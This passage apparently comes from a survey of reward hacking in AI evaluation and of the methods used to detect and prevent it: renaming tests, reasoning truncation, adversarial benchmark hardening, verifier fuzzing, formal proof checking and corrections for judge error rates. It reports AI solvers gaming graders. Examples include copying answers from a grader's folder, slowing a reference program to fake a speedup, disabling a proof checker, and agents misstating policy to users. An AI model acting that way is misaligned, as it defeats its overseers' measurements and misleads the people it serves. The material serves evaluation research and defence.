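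The test renames every train and car (train0 becomes t1, for example) but leaves the colors and other attributes alone. The new task is isomorphic to the old one, meaning that it has the same structure. An answer counts as a shortcut if it gives the right directions with the original names but not with the new ones.

| Submitted answer | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| A train goes east if it has a red car | Right | Right |
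| train0 goes east | Right | Wrong |
| A train goes east if it contains car0 | Right | Wrong |

GPT-5 submitted a longer version of the last answer, with a list of individual cars. This version has the form of a general rule, so a judge reading quickly might pass it.

The evaluator needs to run the solver only once, because the submitted rule is a small program that the evaluator can apply to both versions of the task. The solver's random choices therefore can't affect the comparison. Other tests change the question and ask the model again. *LGMT* (2026) consistently renames the objects in a logic problem and requires the model to give the same verdict on whether a conclusion follows. A survey, *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), describes many such tests, including one in which spelling out an abbreviation should leave the answer unchanged.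 A model that fails one of these tests is unreliable, but it may not have taken a shortcut.

Helff and colleagues used 1,000 tasks at 20 levels of difficulty. Across all models, they found 40 shortcuts at the ten easier levels and 458 at the ten harder ones. About three quarters came from one small model, GPT-5-nano, but the other models also took more shortcuts at the harder levels, with 128 compared with 4 at the easier ones.

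Shortcuts also increased with reasoning effort. GPT-5-mini took none at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. The researchers suggest that models may use some of the extra computation to find and exploit shortcuts. But the share of tasks that GPT-5-mini solved with a rule that survived the renaming also rose, from about 55% at low effort to about 80% at high, so most of the benefit of the extra reasoning was genuine.

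The researchers associate the shortcuts with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. Models that they believe had no such training took no shortcuts. However, of the three Olmo models that had this training, two also took no shortcuts, while Olmo 3.1, which had more of the training, took 13.

Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a training experiment. They trained two copies of an Olmo model with 7 billion parameters for about 500 steps each, one with the usual verifier and one with a verifier that renames the trains. They then scored each copy out of 10 with both verifiers throughout training. For the copy trained with the usual verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. The usual score then kept rising while the score under renaming leveled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. For the copy trained with the renaming verifier,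 the gap stayed near zero. The two runs differed only in the verifier, so the usual verifier very probably caused the shortcuts, though the experiment covers only one small model and one kind of task.

An answer that fails the renaming test doesn't generalize to trains with other names. The test doesn't show how the solver found the answer. A solver would pass if it copied the red-car rule from a leaked solution, and fail if it worked out the rule but submitted a list of trains. The test also misses some rules that fit only the given examples. If all the eastbound trains happen to have short cars, a rule about short cars still passes, even if the intended rule was about color.

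### Cutting the reasoning short

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, interfere with the solver's reasoning instead of its task. They assume that a shortcut usually takes less work than an honest solution, so a solver that uses one should be able to give a passing answer early, however long its written reasoning is. They cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record the average reward at each point. The score is the area under the resulting curve,

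score = ∫₀¹ *R*(*p*) d*p*,

where *R*(*p*) is the average reward when the model has only the first fraction *p* of its reasoning. Suppose an honest solver's forced answers pass 0%, 0%, 20%, 40% and 100% of the time after each successive fifth of its reasoning. The average of these figures, 0.32, approximates its score. A solver that copies a hint might pass 80% of the time after the first fifth and always after that, which gives 0.96. The researchers flag a response if its score is higher than the average for the same model before reinforcement learning. (They call the test TRACE, but it has nothing to do with the benchmark of that name.)

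The researchers tested this on small models they had trained to use planted shortcuts. In one set of math problems, the correct answer appeared before the question, disguised as a problem number. In another, the reward function accepted any negative number. To label the responses in the first set, the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong number and checked whether the model then failed.

For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with hints, the F1 score for detecting shortcuts was close to 1.0 in math, compared with about 0.7 for a model judge that read the reasoning. In programming, the scores were about 0.6 and less than 0.1. The judges were Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so a current judge might do better. But some of these shortcuts leave hardly any trace in the reasoning. For example, models trained with the faulty reward function often solved the problem normally and then put a minus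 sign in front of the answer.

A model can also score high without taking a shortcut. If a problem is easy enough to solve without writing anything down, the model's forced answers will pass from the start. They may also pass early if the model guesses correctly on a multiple-choice question, or if it reaches the right answer early and keeps checking it. The researchers propose measuring the effect of this checking on questions known to have no shortcut and adjusting the threshold accordingly. A model that remembers a problem from its training data would presumably score high too, and whether that counts as a shortcut depends on the task.

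The test can also miss shortcuts. If the original model already used them, the threshold will be too high. A shortcut that takes many steps may look like honest effort, although a judge is more likely to find it in the written reasoning. The test also requires interrupting the model's reasoning, which developers of commercial models seldom let outsiders do.

The scores can also help find an unknown shortcut. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by score and gave both groups to a language model, which correctly identified the problem numbers as the source of the answers. An evaluator can then delete the numbers.

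### Attacking the benchmark first

Evaluators can look for shortcuts themselves before a solver reveals one. Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, the automated attacker that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks. It first finds the places in a benchmark's code where the grader handles something the solver controls. It then checks those places for eight common kinds of flaw and writes an attack, which it must run through the benchmark's official entry point. It reported 219 distinct flaws in the ten benchmarks.

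A coding agent then patched the benchmarks. The patches stopped nearly all the original attacks, but when BenchJack attacked again, the share of tasks it could pass by cheating had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Within three rounds of attack and repair, that share fell below 10% on these four and to zero on two. The remaining benchmarks have flaws in their basic design, such as running the solver and the grader in the same process. Patching individual flaws doesn't help much there, because the solver can still reach the grader by another route.

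Only attacking and patching a grader may make it reject honest work too. To avoid this, Zhong, Segal and colleagues use three language-model agents in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026). A hacker tries to pass without doing the task, a fixer patches the grader, and a solver tries the task honestly. The patch is kept only if the solver still passes.

The researchers also let the hacker read the grader's code, which revealed attacks it would probably have missed otherwise. On KernelBench, a benchmark in which solvers write fast programs for graphics processors, the grader calculates speedup by dividing the running time of a reference program by the submission's running time. In one task, a hacker slowed down the reference program and earned a reported speedup of 93,862 times. None of 49 attempts without access to the code found this trick.

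The loop worked much better on KernelBench than on Terminal-Bench. The researchers collected published exploits and had a stronger model try them. On KernelBench, the share that succeeded fell from 62% to 0%, but on Terminal-Bench it fell only from 50% to 39%. All the KernelBench tasks in the experiment share a grader, so a patch for one can protect the rest, whereas many Terminal-Bench tasks have their own tests.

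On KernelBench, the fixer blocked a standard function for loading code along with the exploits, so an honest solver that needed that function would have failed. To save time, the researchers had checked the patches with a reference solution instead of a solver. The check missed the problem because the reference solution didn't use that function.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) extended the method in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. They first moved the grader to a separate environment that receives only the solver's expected output files. Each later patch had to pass a review, accept a collection of known honest solutions, and allow a new solver to succeed. The table gives their results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks that a weaker model had hardened. For comparison, they also collected up to 15 successful attacks per task and patched the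 tasks against all of them at once, with and without the checks on honest solutions.

| Version of the tasks | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without help that succeed | Attacks with published exploits that succeed | Attacks with the grader's code that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Grader moved | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Grader moved, one repair with checks | 93.8% | 24.5% | 15.4% | 83.3% |
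| Grader moved, one repair without checks | 83.0% | 18.6% | 8.8% | 72.5% |
| Grader moved, repeated repairs with checks | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The single repair without checks blocked more attacks than the one with checks, but about one in ten honest attempts that used to pass now failed. In oracle theory's terms, it made the grader closer to sound but less complete. Repeated repairs did better on both counts, but attackers who could read the grader's code, as anyone can with a public benchmark, still succeeded 63% of the time.

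The attackers had instructions to cheat, so these rates measure how vulnerable the tasks are, not how often solvers would cheat unprompted. A model judge also had to confirm each successful attack, so its errors affect the rates.

### Fuzzing and repairing the checks

Moving the grader doesn't help if the grader accepts wrong answers. Software testers look for such weaknesses by *fuzzing*, or feeding a program many unusual or faulty inputs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) applies fuzzing to verifiers used in training. Ray generates wrong answers of known types, gives them to a verifier and to a stricter reference version, and examines the answers that only the stricter version rejects.

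Ray deliberately wrote some verifiers with common bugs, such as accepting the first number anywhere in a response. The buggy math verifier accepted 83% of the wrong answers, and the buggy code verifier accepted 56%. For code, refusing to count printed text as a result roughly halved the rate, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero. Because Ray planted the bugs, these rates don't measure how common such bugs are, but they are evidence that a small amount of fuzzing can find them before training begins.

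The open-source verifier math-verify did better but still accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers. All ten contained the right number but never stated it as the final answer, so whether they are wrong depends on whether the grading rule requires that. Another verifier accepted none of the 60, but it could read only 76 of the 100 responses in the test, compared with 90 for math-verify.

Metamorphic testing can be used on verifiers too. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote correct math answers without changing their meaning, for example by adding a period at the end, and checked whether four common verifiers still accepted them. Acceptance ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Xin also added or subtracted 1 to make answers wrong. One verifier rejected all the altered answers when the correct value was below 10,000 and accepted all of them from 10,000 up. It allows a relative error of 0.0001, and

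|10,001 − 10,000| / 10,000 = 0.0001.

For software tasks, the equivalent weakness is a test suite that accepts incorrect code. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write incorrect patches for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. In 14 of the tasks, at least one incorrect patch passed all the tests. This weakness may already affect published scores, because across 134 submissions to the benchmark, success rates were about 14 percentage points higher on these 14 tasks than on the others, after adjusting for human-rated difficulty. But the 14 tasks come from only two software projects, so other differences between the tasks may explain the gap.

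Rajan then had a language model write additional tests for 11 weak tasks. A model judge decided that the new tests would catch the incorrect patches in 10 of the 11. Rajan ran a sample of eight tests the judge had endorsed, and only one worked as intended. Six failed on the correct solution. One required a function to decode special characters, though the function is meant to encode them. The judge had assessed what the tests were meant to check and missed the errors in the tests themselves.

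Rajan then ran every new test on the correct solution before showing the test to the judge. This eliminated 65 of 105 tests, or 61.9%. With retries, the procedure still repaired 9 of the 11 tasks. That count is somewhat uncertain because the judge still predicts whether a test would catch the incorrect patch. A test that accepts one correct solution may also reject others.

Better tests may make a score more accurate without making the trained model much better. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short programming tasks. Zhang rewarded some copies using the original tests, about three per task, and the others using about 105 generated tests per task. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 percentage points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs had confirmed bugs. On new problems, the copies trained with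 more tests scored only 0.2 points higher.

The training lasted only 400 steps, and the faulty programs contained ordinary mistakes that the untrained model also made. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models, or models that learn to cheat deliberately, would be equally unaffected.

### What hardening costs

Most of these studies test graders against deliberate attacks, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often solvers take shortcuts unprompted when an honest solution is available. Thirteen models worked on tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs, and a program flagged exploits from the record of commands and file accesses. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight tool calls. It used two calls to find a folder of data meant for the grader and copy the identifiers from there.

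Thaman then tried four changes to the environment, separately and together.

| Change | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes in intermediate files | 5.2% |
| Verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Removal of unnecessary files | 4.1% |
| Separate grader with strict input rules and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

Together, the changes reduced the share of runs with an exploit by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms), to about 0.8%. The share of tasks solved stayed about the same, at 83.2% before and 82.8% after. If each change had worked independently of the others, about 1.3% of runs would still have had an exploit, so the changes seem to complement one another. After the grader's folder was removed, o3 did the log task by the intended method.

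The remaining 0.8% may be too low, because the program detects only the kinds of exploit that Thaman wrote rules for. A manual check of 50 unflagged runs found no missed exploits, but a sample of that size could easily miss something that happens in 1% of runs. A low rate on easy tasks is also weak evidence about harder ones, because all 13 models had higher exploit rates on harder versions of the tasks, where the honest solution takes more work. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and o3's from 11.8% to 19.6%.

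Thaman's environments have no network access, so the results don't cover downloads like the one in the telecom task. Many realistic tasks need the network to install software or read documentation. Solvers also need many of the files that could help them cheat, since a programmer fixing a bug normally reads the project's tests and history. Removing network access and these files makes cheating harder, but it also makes the task less realistic and may hurt honest work, as hiding the tests did in ImpossibleBench.

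Hardening also closes only the shortcuts that a person or an attacking model has identified. Thaman expects diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits, unless evaluators keep updating their environments. The rounds of attack and repair are one way to keep them updated, but a final round without a successful attack shows only that this particular attacker found nothing.

Neither a better sandbox nor stricter tests would have stopped the copying in the telecom task. The task's designers could take the labels off the internet, but other copies may exist, possibly in the training data of later models. They could also make the old labels useless by generating new records with new labels for each evaluation. The new labels would have to stay private until the evaluation was over.

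## What if the method itself must be handed in?

Some tasks require the solver to submit its method along with its answer. A teacher who asks for 17 × 24 can also ask for the working: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, and 340 + 68 = 408. A judge can then check the working like any other part of the result, so the method check becomes an outcome check.

But a solver that copied 408 from an answer file can write out the same correct working afterwards, so a valid argument doesn't prove that the solver used it to find the answer. This doesn't matter to a mathematician who needs a theorem and can use any valid proof of it. But a teacher who wants to know whether a student can find proofs learns little from one the student looked up.

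Checks of submitted methods are most reliable for formal proofs and least reliable for arguments in ordinary prose.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A formal proof spells out every step so precisely that a computer can check it against the rules of logic. People used to write these proofs by hand, and Hales recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that one on sphere packing took about 20 years of human work. AI systems now write much longer ones. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, generated in 11 days.

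Nobody has to read all those lines, because a small program called the kernel checks them. In Lean, the system most popular with mathematicians, each statement is a type and a proof is an object of that type. The kernel checks that the submitted object has that type. If the kernel works correctly and the axioms are consistent, any submission it accepts is a valid proof of the given formal statement.

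The guarantee holds only if the kernel checks the submission. In the theorem-proving task where the agent switched off the proof checker, the kernel would have rejected the agent's proof object because it had the wrong type. Isolating the grader didn't help, because the setting that disabled the check was inside the submission. Zheng and colleagues argue that banning this one setting would leave the underlying problem in place. The evaluator has to control everything that determines what acceptance means and take only the proof from the solver.

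In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) use Comparator, a tool from Lean's developers, to grade attempts at 68 open mathematical problems. They supply the formal statement, and Comparator builds the submission in an isolated environment. It checks that the submission proves exactly that statement, with the same underlying definitions and no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It then runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again, ignoring the result of the agent's own compilation. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends Comparator for protection against malicious proofs, a category in which it includes unreviewed AI proofs.

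Less careful graders have accepted invalid work. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), at least three proofs credited to the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on a bug in older versions of Lean.

The kernel can have bugs too. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the proof exploited a missing check. The developers fixed the bug an hour after someone reported it. The proof also passed a week-old version of an independent checker by exploiting an unrelated bug in that checker. Comparator did not protect against the kernel bug, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026).

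De Moura (2026) announced in October, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, that Lean comes with four additional kernels. One of them has been formally proved consistent, though the proof assumes that set theory is consistent. An evaluator can run a submission through all of them, so that an invalid proof would have to get past every one.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A kernel can't determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. In this version, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. But Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

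That mistake would become apparent when nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because it makes the proof easier. The formal statement may also cover only part of the result. OpenAI recently released 290 theorems with Lean code, and for about 38 of them, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. In one case, the paper proves a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

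Software has the same problem. Verus is a tool for proving that a Rust program satisfies a contract, made up of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied contracts and proofs that language models had written for existing functions in 762 tasks. One function returns a shortest list from a collection. The generated contract required the output to have the minimum length, but not to come from the collection. For the collection {[1, 2], [3]}, it would allow the output [9]. Verus accepted the contract because the function satisfies it.

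The researchers compared each accepted contract with a reference contract (*P*₀, *Q*₀) by asking Verus to prove that

*P* ⇔ *P*₀ and *Q* ⇔ *Q*₀.

Verus could prove equivalence for only 46.8% of the accepted contracts. The rest aren't all wrong, since a failed proof attempt is not a counterexample. But about 24% of the accepted contracts showed stronger evidence of a problem, usually by mishandling a test case. Testing alone would have missed many differences, because Verus could prove equivalence for only 63.2% of the contracts that passed every test case.

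Screening flagged 61 of the 762 reference contracts for review, and reviewers found a probable defect in 36 of them. After one of these was repaired, 10 of the 11 generated contracts that had failed against it were equivalent to the repaired version.

Even a perfect contract of this kind restricts only inputs and outputs, so in the merge-sort exercise Verus would accept a verified insertion sort.

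### Proofs that a program ran

Verifiable computation addresses a different claim, that a stated program produced a certain output from a certain input. One computer, the prover, runs the program and sends the output with a short cryptographic proof. Another, the verifier, can check the proof with much less work than rerunning a long computation would take.

Many such systems work roughly as follows:

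1. The prover records the computation as a table with one row per step. Each row has to follow from the previous one by the program's rules.
2. It encodes the table as polynomials, in such a way that the rows obey the rules if a certain equation between polynomials holds everywhere.
3. It sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the polynomials, so that it can't change them later.
4. The verifier picks a random point and checks the equation there.

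Two different polynomials of degree at most *d* agree on at most *d* points. So if the equation is false and the verifier chooses one of *N* points at random, the check passes with probability at most *d*/*N*. For a degree of one million and 2¹²⁸ points, this bound is about 3 × 10⁻³³. The system's security also depends on the prover being unable to forge the fingerprint.

An instructor could publish a merge-sort program and require a proof that the program produced the submitted list. A student could still sort the list with insertion sort first, but would also have to run the merge sort to construct the proof.

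This works because the instructor can write merge sort as a program. For the telecom task, nobody has a program that defines honest entity resolution, and if they did, there would be little left for the agent to do. The agent could instead submit its own program, with a proof that the program produced the clusters from the billing records alone. The proof would show that the program didn't download anything while it ran. But the agent could have pasted the labels into the program beforehand, so someone would still have to read the code.

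An evaluator could also treat the language model itself as the program. The proof would then show that a specific model produced a given text from a given input, which would expose a developer who had secretly substituted another model. It wouldn't expose a shortcut, because the proof would be valid whether the model copied the answer or worked it out. Producing the proof also takes far more computation than running the model, which is a serious obstacle for large models.

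### Procedures and logs

In customer service and medicine, agents often have to follow written procedures. Some of the rules concern only the order of events, such as getting consent before sharing a patient's information, and a program can check these against the log, as with the support-desk rules.

Agents often break such rules and still get the right result. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that act on behalf of patients, agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. In 164 they acted without a necessary permission, and in 126 they did or wrote something without the necessary evidence.

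Other rules require interpretation. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had a GPT-5 judge assess three agents on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks. The judge received the written policy, the correct outcome and the full transcript. A run counted as a proper success only if it reached the right end state and the agent followed the policy, described it accurately, did what it claimed to have done, reported data correctly, respected the user's wishes and answered the user's questions.

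| Agent | Retail: right end state | Retail: also passes all six checks | Airline: right end state | Airline: also passes all six checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Depending on the agent and the domain, 27% to 78% of the successes failed at least one check. In retail, Mistral reached the correct end state more often than Kimi, but Kimi more often did so without failing a check.

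Many of these failures concern what the agent told the user, not how it reached the end state. In the airline tasks, 47.8% of Kimi's violations were false statements about the policy and 30.4% were actions that broke it. An agent that invents a rule has treated the customer badly, but it may still have changed the booking by the intended method, so the 27% to 78% range doesn't measure how often agents took shortcuts.

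Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 93.8% to 95.2% of the flags, depending on the agent. Some of the wrong flags were quibbles about wording, such as "forfeited" instead of "non-refundable". These figures measure only how often a flag is right, so the judge may have missed other violations.

The choice of rules also strongly affects the number of violations. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs that earned a perfect reward. But one common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which the protocol forbids but may be harmless.

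Someone also has to turn the written procedure into checkable rules. For *PolicyGuide* (2026), two researchers separately worked out the required order of events from a telecom support manual, then compared their versions and agreed on one. Under the resulting checks, a standard agent reached the right outcome by a valid procedure in 17.5% of 160 runs. An agent guided through the whole workflow did so in 56.2%.

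A log of actions records what the agent actually did, unlike working that a solver writes out afterwards, but it doesn't establish why the agent did it. Suppose one agent decides to grant a refund and then looks up the customer's eligibility as a formality, while another decides only after seeing the result. If both customers are eligible, the logs can be identical. Both agents accessed the result, but it influenced only the second agent's decision, which may not matter to a company that only requires the lookup. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their audit can't detect an agent that reaches a correct output through flawed reasoning.

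### Marking written proofs

Most proofs and worked solutions are written in ordinary prose, so a person or a model has to judge whether each step follows. The final answer is a poor guide to whether the method is valid. For example, a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, by an invalid method.

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, tested model graders on 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. They started from correct solutions and planted errors that should cost a certain number of points out of 7. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa,

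κ = 1 − (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*O*ᵢⱼ) / (Σ *w*ᵢⱼ*E*ᵢⱼ), where *w*ᵢⱼ = (*i* − *j*)²/49.

Here *O*ᵢⱼ is how often one grader gives *i* points and the other *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is how often this would happen by chance. A disagreement of two points counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

Two human experts marking proofs reached an agreement of κ = 0.76. No model reached 0.70, even when given a correct solution and a marking scheme. Without the solution and scheme, the best model reached 0.53, because it also had to work out what a correct proof would require.

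Three of the four models in a more detailed comparison marked too generously. With a standard prompt, Gemini 3 Pro gave 1.35 points too many on average, Qwen3.5-27B 1.73 and Kimi-K2.5 2.24, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 0.69 too few. Generous marking is the more worrying error if the judge is meant to catch faulty methods. Ospanov and colleagues reduced it by having the model argue for each possible mark and then repeatedly assess those arguments. This cut Gemini's average excess to 0.34 points and raised its κ from 0.45 to 0.63. Newer models may do better, and six problems are a small sample for comparing graders.

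Models can also be too strict. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had to explain why correct proofs were correct. Two models from 2025 differed widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized 91 of the 103 correct proofs and Claude Sonnet 4 recognized only 27, for false rejection rates of about 12% and 74%. The stronger models were still much better at verifying correct reasoning than at diagnosing errors.

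*GTBench* (2026) compared a model judge with three human experts on graph theory proofs and found agreement scores of 0.48 to 0.64, mostly in the range it calls moderate. They also sometimes disagreed about what was wrong with a proof. A judge may therefore give the right verdict for the wrong reason, which makes its feedback less useful.

### Translating prose into Lean

Since models are unreliable at grading prose, an evaluator might have a model translate a written proof into Lean and let Lean's kernel check it. But a failed translation is weak evidence of an error in the proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to find the first faulty step in a written proof. A blind audit of 30 steps it had classed as mathematical errors found that 13 were sound. Most of those 13 were misclassified because the Lean version had failed for technical reasons.

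A successful translation can be misleading too. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1

is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The proof factored *p*(*x*) as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong. At *x* = 0, for example, this product is −1 but *p*(0) is 1. The researchers asked the model to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). The kernel was right to accept the proof, but the student who wrote the original would still deserve to lose marks.

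The same thing happens in research. OpenAI published a written proof and a Lean proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds. Bastounis and colleagues found that the two differ in several places. The written proof bounds one quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, whereas the Lean proof uses five and a different series. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't verify every step of the written argument. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written argument is wrong.

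They also prove that faithful translation is in general harder than the halting problem, because mathematical prose can be ambiguous. Like Rice's theorem, this result rules out an algorithm that handles every possible case. A person can often compare a short proof with its translation, but this is another judgment about meaning, which the kernel can't make.

Even a faithful translation doesn't show where the argument came from. Adamczewski and Bloom note that it can be hard to judge whether a model derived a solution or reproduced it from the literature. They chose problems that were still open, so that there was no complete published solution to copy, and didn't try to settle the question from the submitted proof.

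## What do a judge's error rates mean for a score?

Suppose a solver attempts 2,000 tasks and passes the outcome check on 1,000 of them, using a shortcut on 100 of those. A judge reads the 1,000 passing runs, catches 60% of the shortcuts and wrongly flags 5% of the other 900 runs.

| | Judge flags | Judge accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Honest runs | 45 | 855 | 900 |
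| Total | 105 | 895 | 1,000 |

The false rejection rate is only 5%, but 45 of the 105 flags (43%) are wrong because honest runs outnumber shortcuts nine to one. Of the 895 runs the judge accepts, 40 (4.5%) are shortcuts.

### Base rates

The *base rate*, or prevalence, is the share of passing runs that are shortcuts. If it is π, the judge's precision is

precision = π*s* / (π*s* + (1 − π)*f*),

where *s* is the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of shortcuts it flags, and *f* is its false rejection rate. Now suppose that only 1% of the 1,000 runs are shortcuts. The same judge catches 6 of the 10 but also flags about 50 of the 990 honest runs, so only 11% of its flags are right.

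At that base rate, the judge also makes the score less accurate. The solver's honest score is 990 out of 2,000, or 49.5%. Counting every pass gives 50.0%, but counting only the accepted runs gives 47.2%. With these error rates, the judge makes the score less accurate whenever the base rate is below about 3.4%. In the original example, the accepted runs give 44.8%, close to the honest score of 45%, but only because the 40 missed shortcuts nearly cancel the 45 wrong flags.

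High precision may result more from a large share of invalid runs than from an accurate judge. A verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) rejected 83 of 137 invalid runs on retail tasks (61%) and 16 of 92 correct ones (17%). Its precision, the share of rejected runs that were invalid, was 84% because most of the runs were invalid. If one run in ten had been invalid, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 28%.

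Base rates can differ widely between solvers on the same benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, Luo and colleagues found confirmed violations in 24% of the tasks Claude Opus 4.7 passed, 73% for Claude Fable 5, 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. These rates also come from model judges, and the solvers didn't all run under the same conditions. If the rates are roughly right, 97% of our example judge's flags on Fable 5 would be correct, but more than half of the Fable 5 runs it accepted would still be shortcuts. Every flag on GPT-6 Astra would be a mistake.

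### Correcting the count

An evaluator who knows a judge's error rates can estimate the base rate from the share of runs it flags. *Specificity* is the share of honest runs that the judge passes, or one minus its false rejection rate. Flags come from both groups of runs, so

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for the prevalence, which gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, named after a 1978 paper on disease screening:

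prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, the flag rate is 105/1,000, so the estimate is

(0.105 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.055 / 0.55 = 0.10.

The formula recovers the 10%, and with it the honest score of 45%. This corrects the total, but it doesn't show which 40 of the accepted runs used shortcuts, so the formula can't be used to decide which runs to exclude.

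Evaluators have to estimate the error rates from a calibration set of runs that people have labeled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. If the calibration set has 100 honest runs and 100 shortcuts, and the judge rejects 5% of the honest runs and accepts 40% of the shortcuts, the 95% interval for the example runs from 0% to 17%. Most of the width comes from uncertainty about the false rejection rate, so labeling more honest runs would narrow the interval most.

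The human labels may also give a more precise score when used to estimate it directly than when used to calibrate a judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two uses with a fixed number of labels. On Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two responses, direct estimation was more precise than calibrating any of the seven judges they tried.

### Typical error rates in mathematics

Researchers have measured verifier errors most thoroughly for final answers in mathematics. Gupta and Joshi report the error rates below, from studies of three kinds of verifier. The last two columns apply these rates to a weak and a strong solver.

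| Verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Reported score if true accuracy is 20% | Reported score if true accuracy is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 18% | 81% |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 44% | 79% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 14% | 55% |

The language model more than doubles the weak solver's score and lowers the strong solver's by 11 points, so the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 35. Most of the rule-based checker's errors are false rejections, often caused by formatting. Its false rejection rate averages 7% to 14% across mathematics benchmarks but is 42% to 65% on general science questions. The reward model's error rates come from a test with artificially corrupted wrong answers, so they may not hold for a solver's own mistakes.

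None of these verifiers checks the method, so the table doesn't show how often a judge would miss a shortcut. It does suggest that error rates of tens of percent are common for language models even on the simpler task of checking whether an answer is right.

### When the correction fails

The correction allows the base rate to differ between the calibration set and the scored runs, but it assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. If the example judge flags 10% of honest runs, but the evaluator measured 5% on cleaner, scripted ones, the judge flags 150 of the 1,000 runs and the formula gives a prevalence of 18% instead of 10%. An error in the sensitivity also changes the estimate. If the false positive rate is 5% as measured but the true sensitivity is 60%, an evaluator who used 88%, about what ImpossibleBench's judges achieved on contest problems, would estimate a prevalence of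 6.6%.

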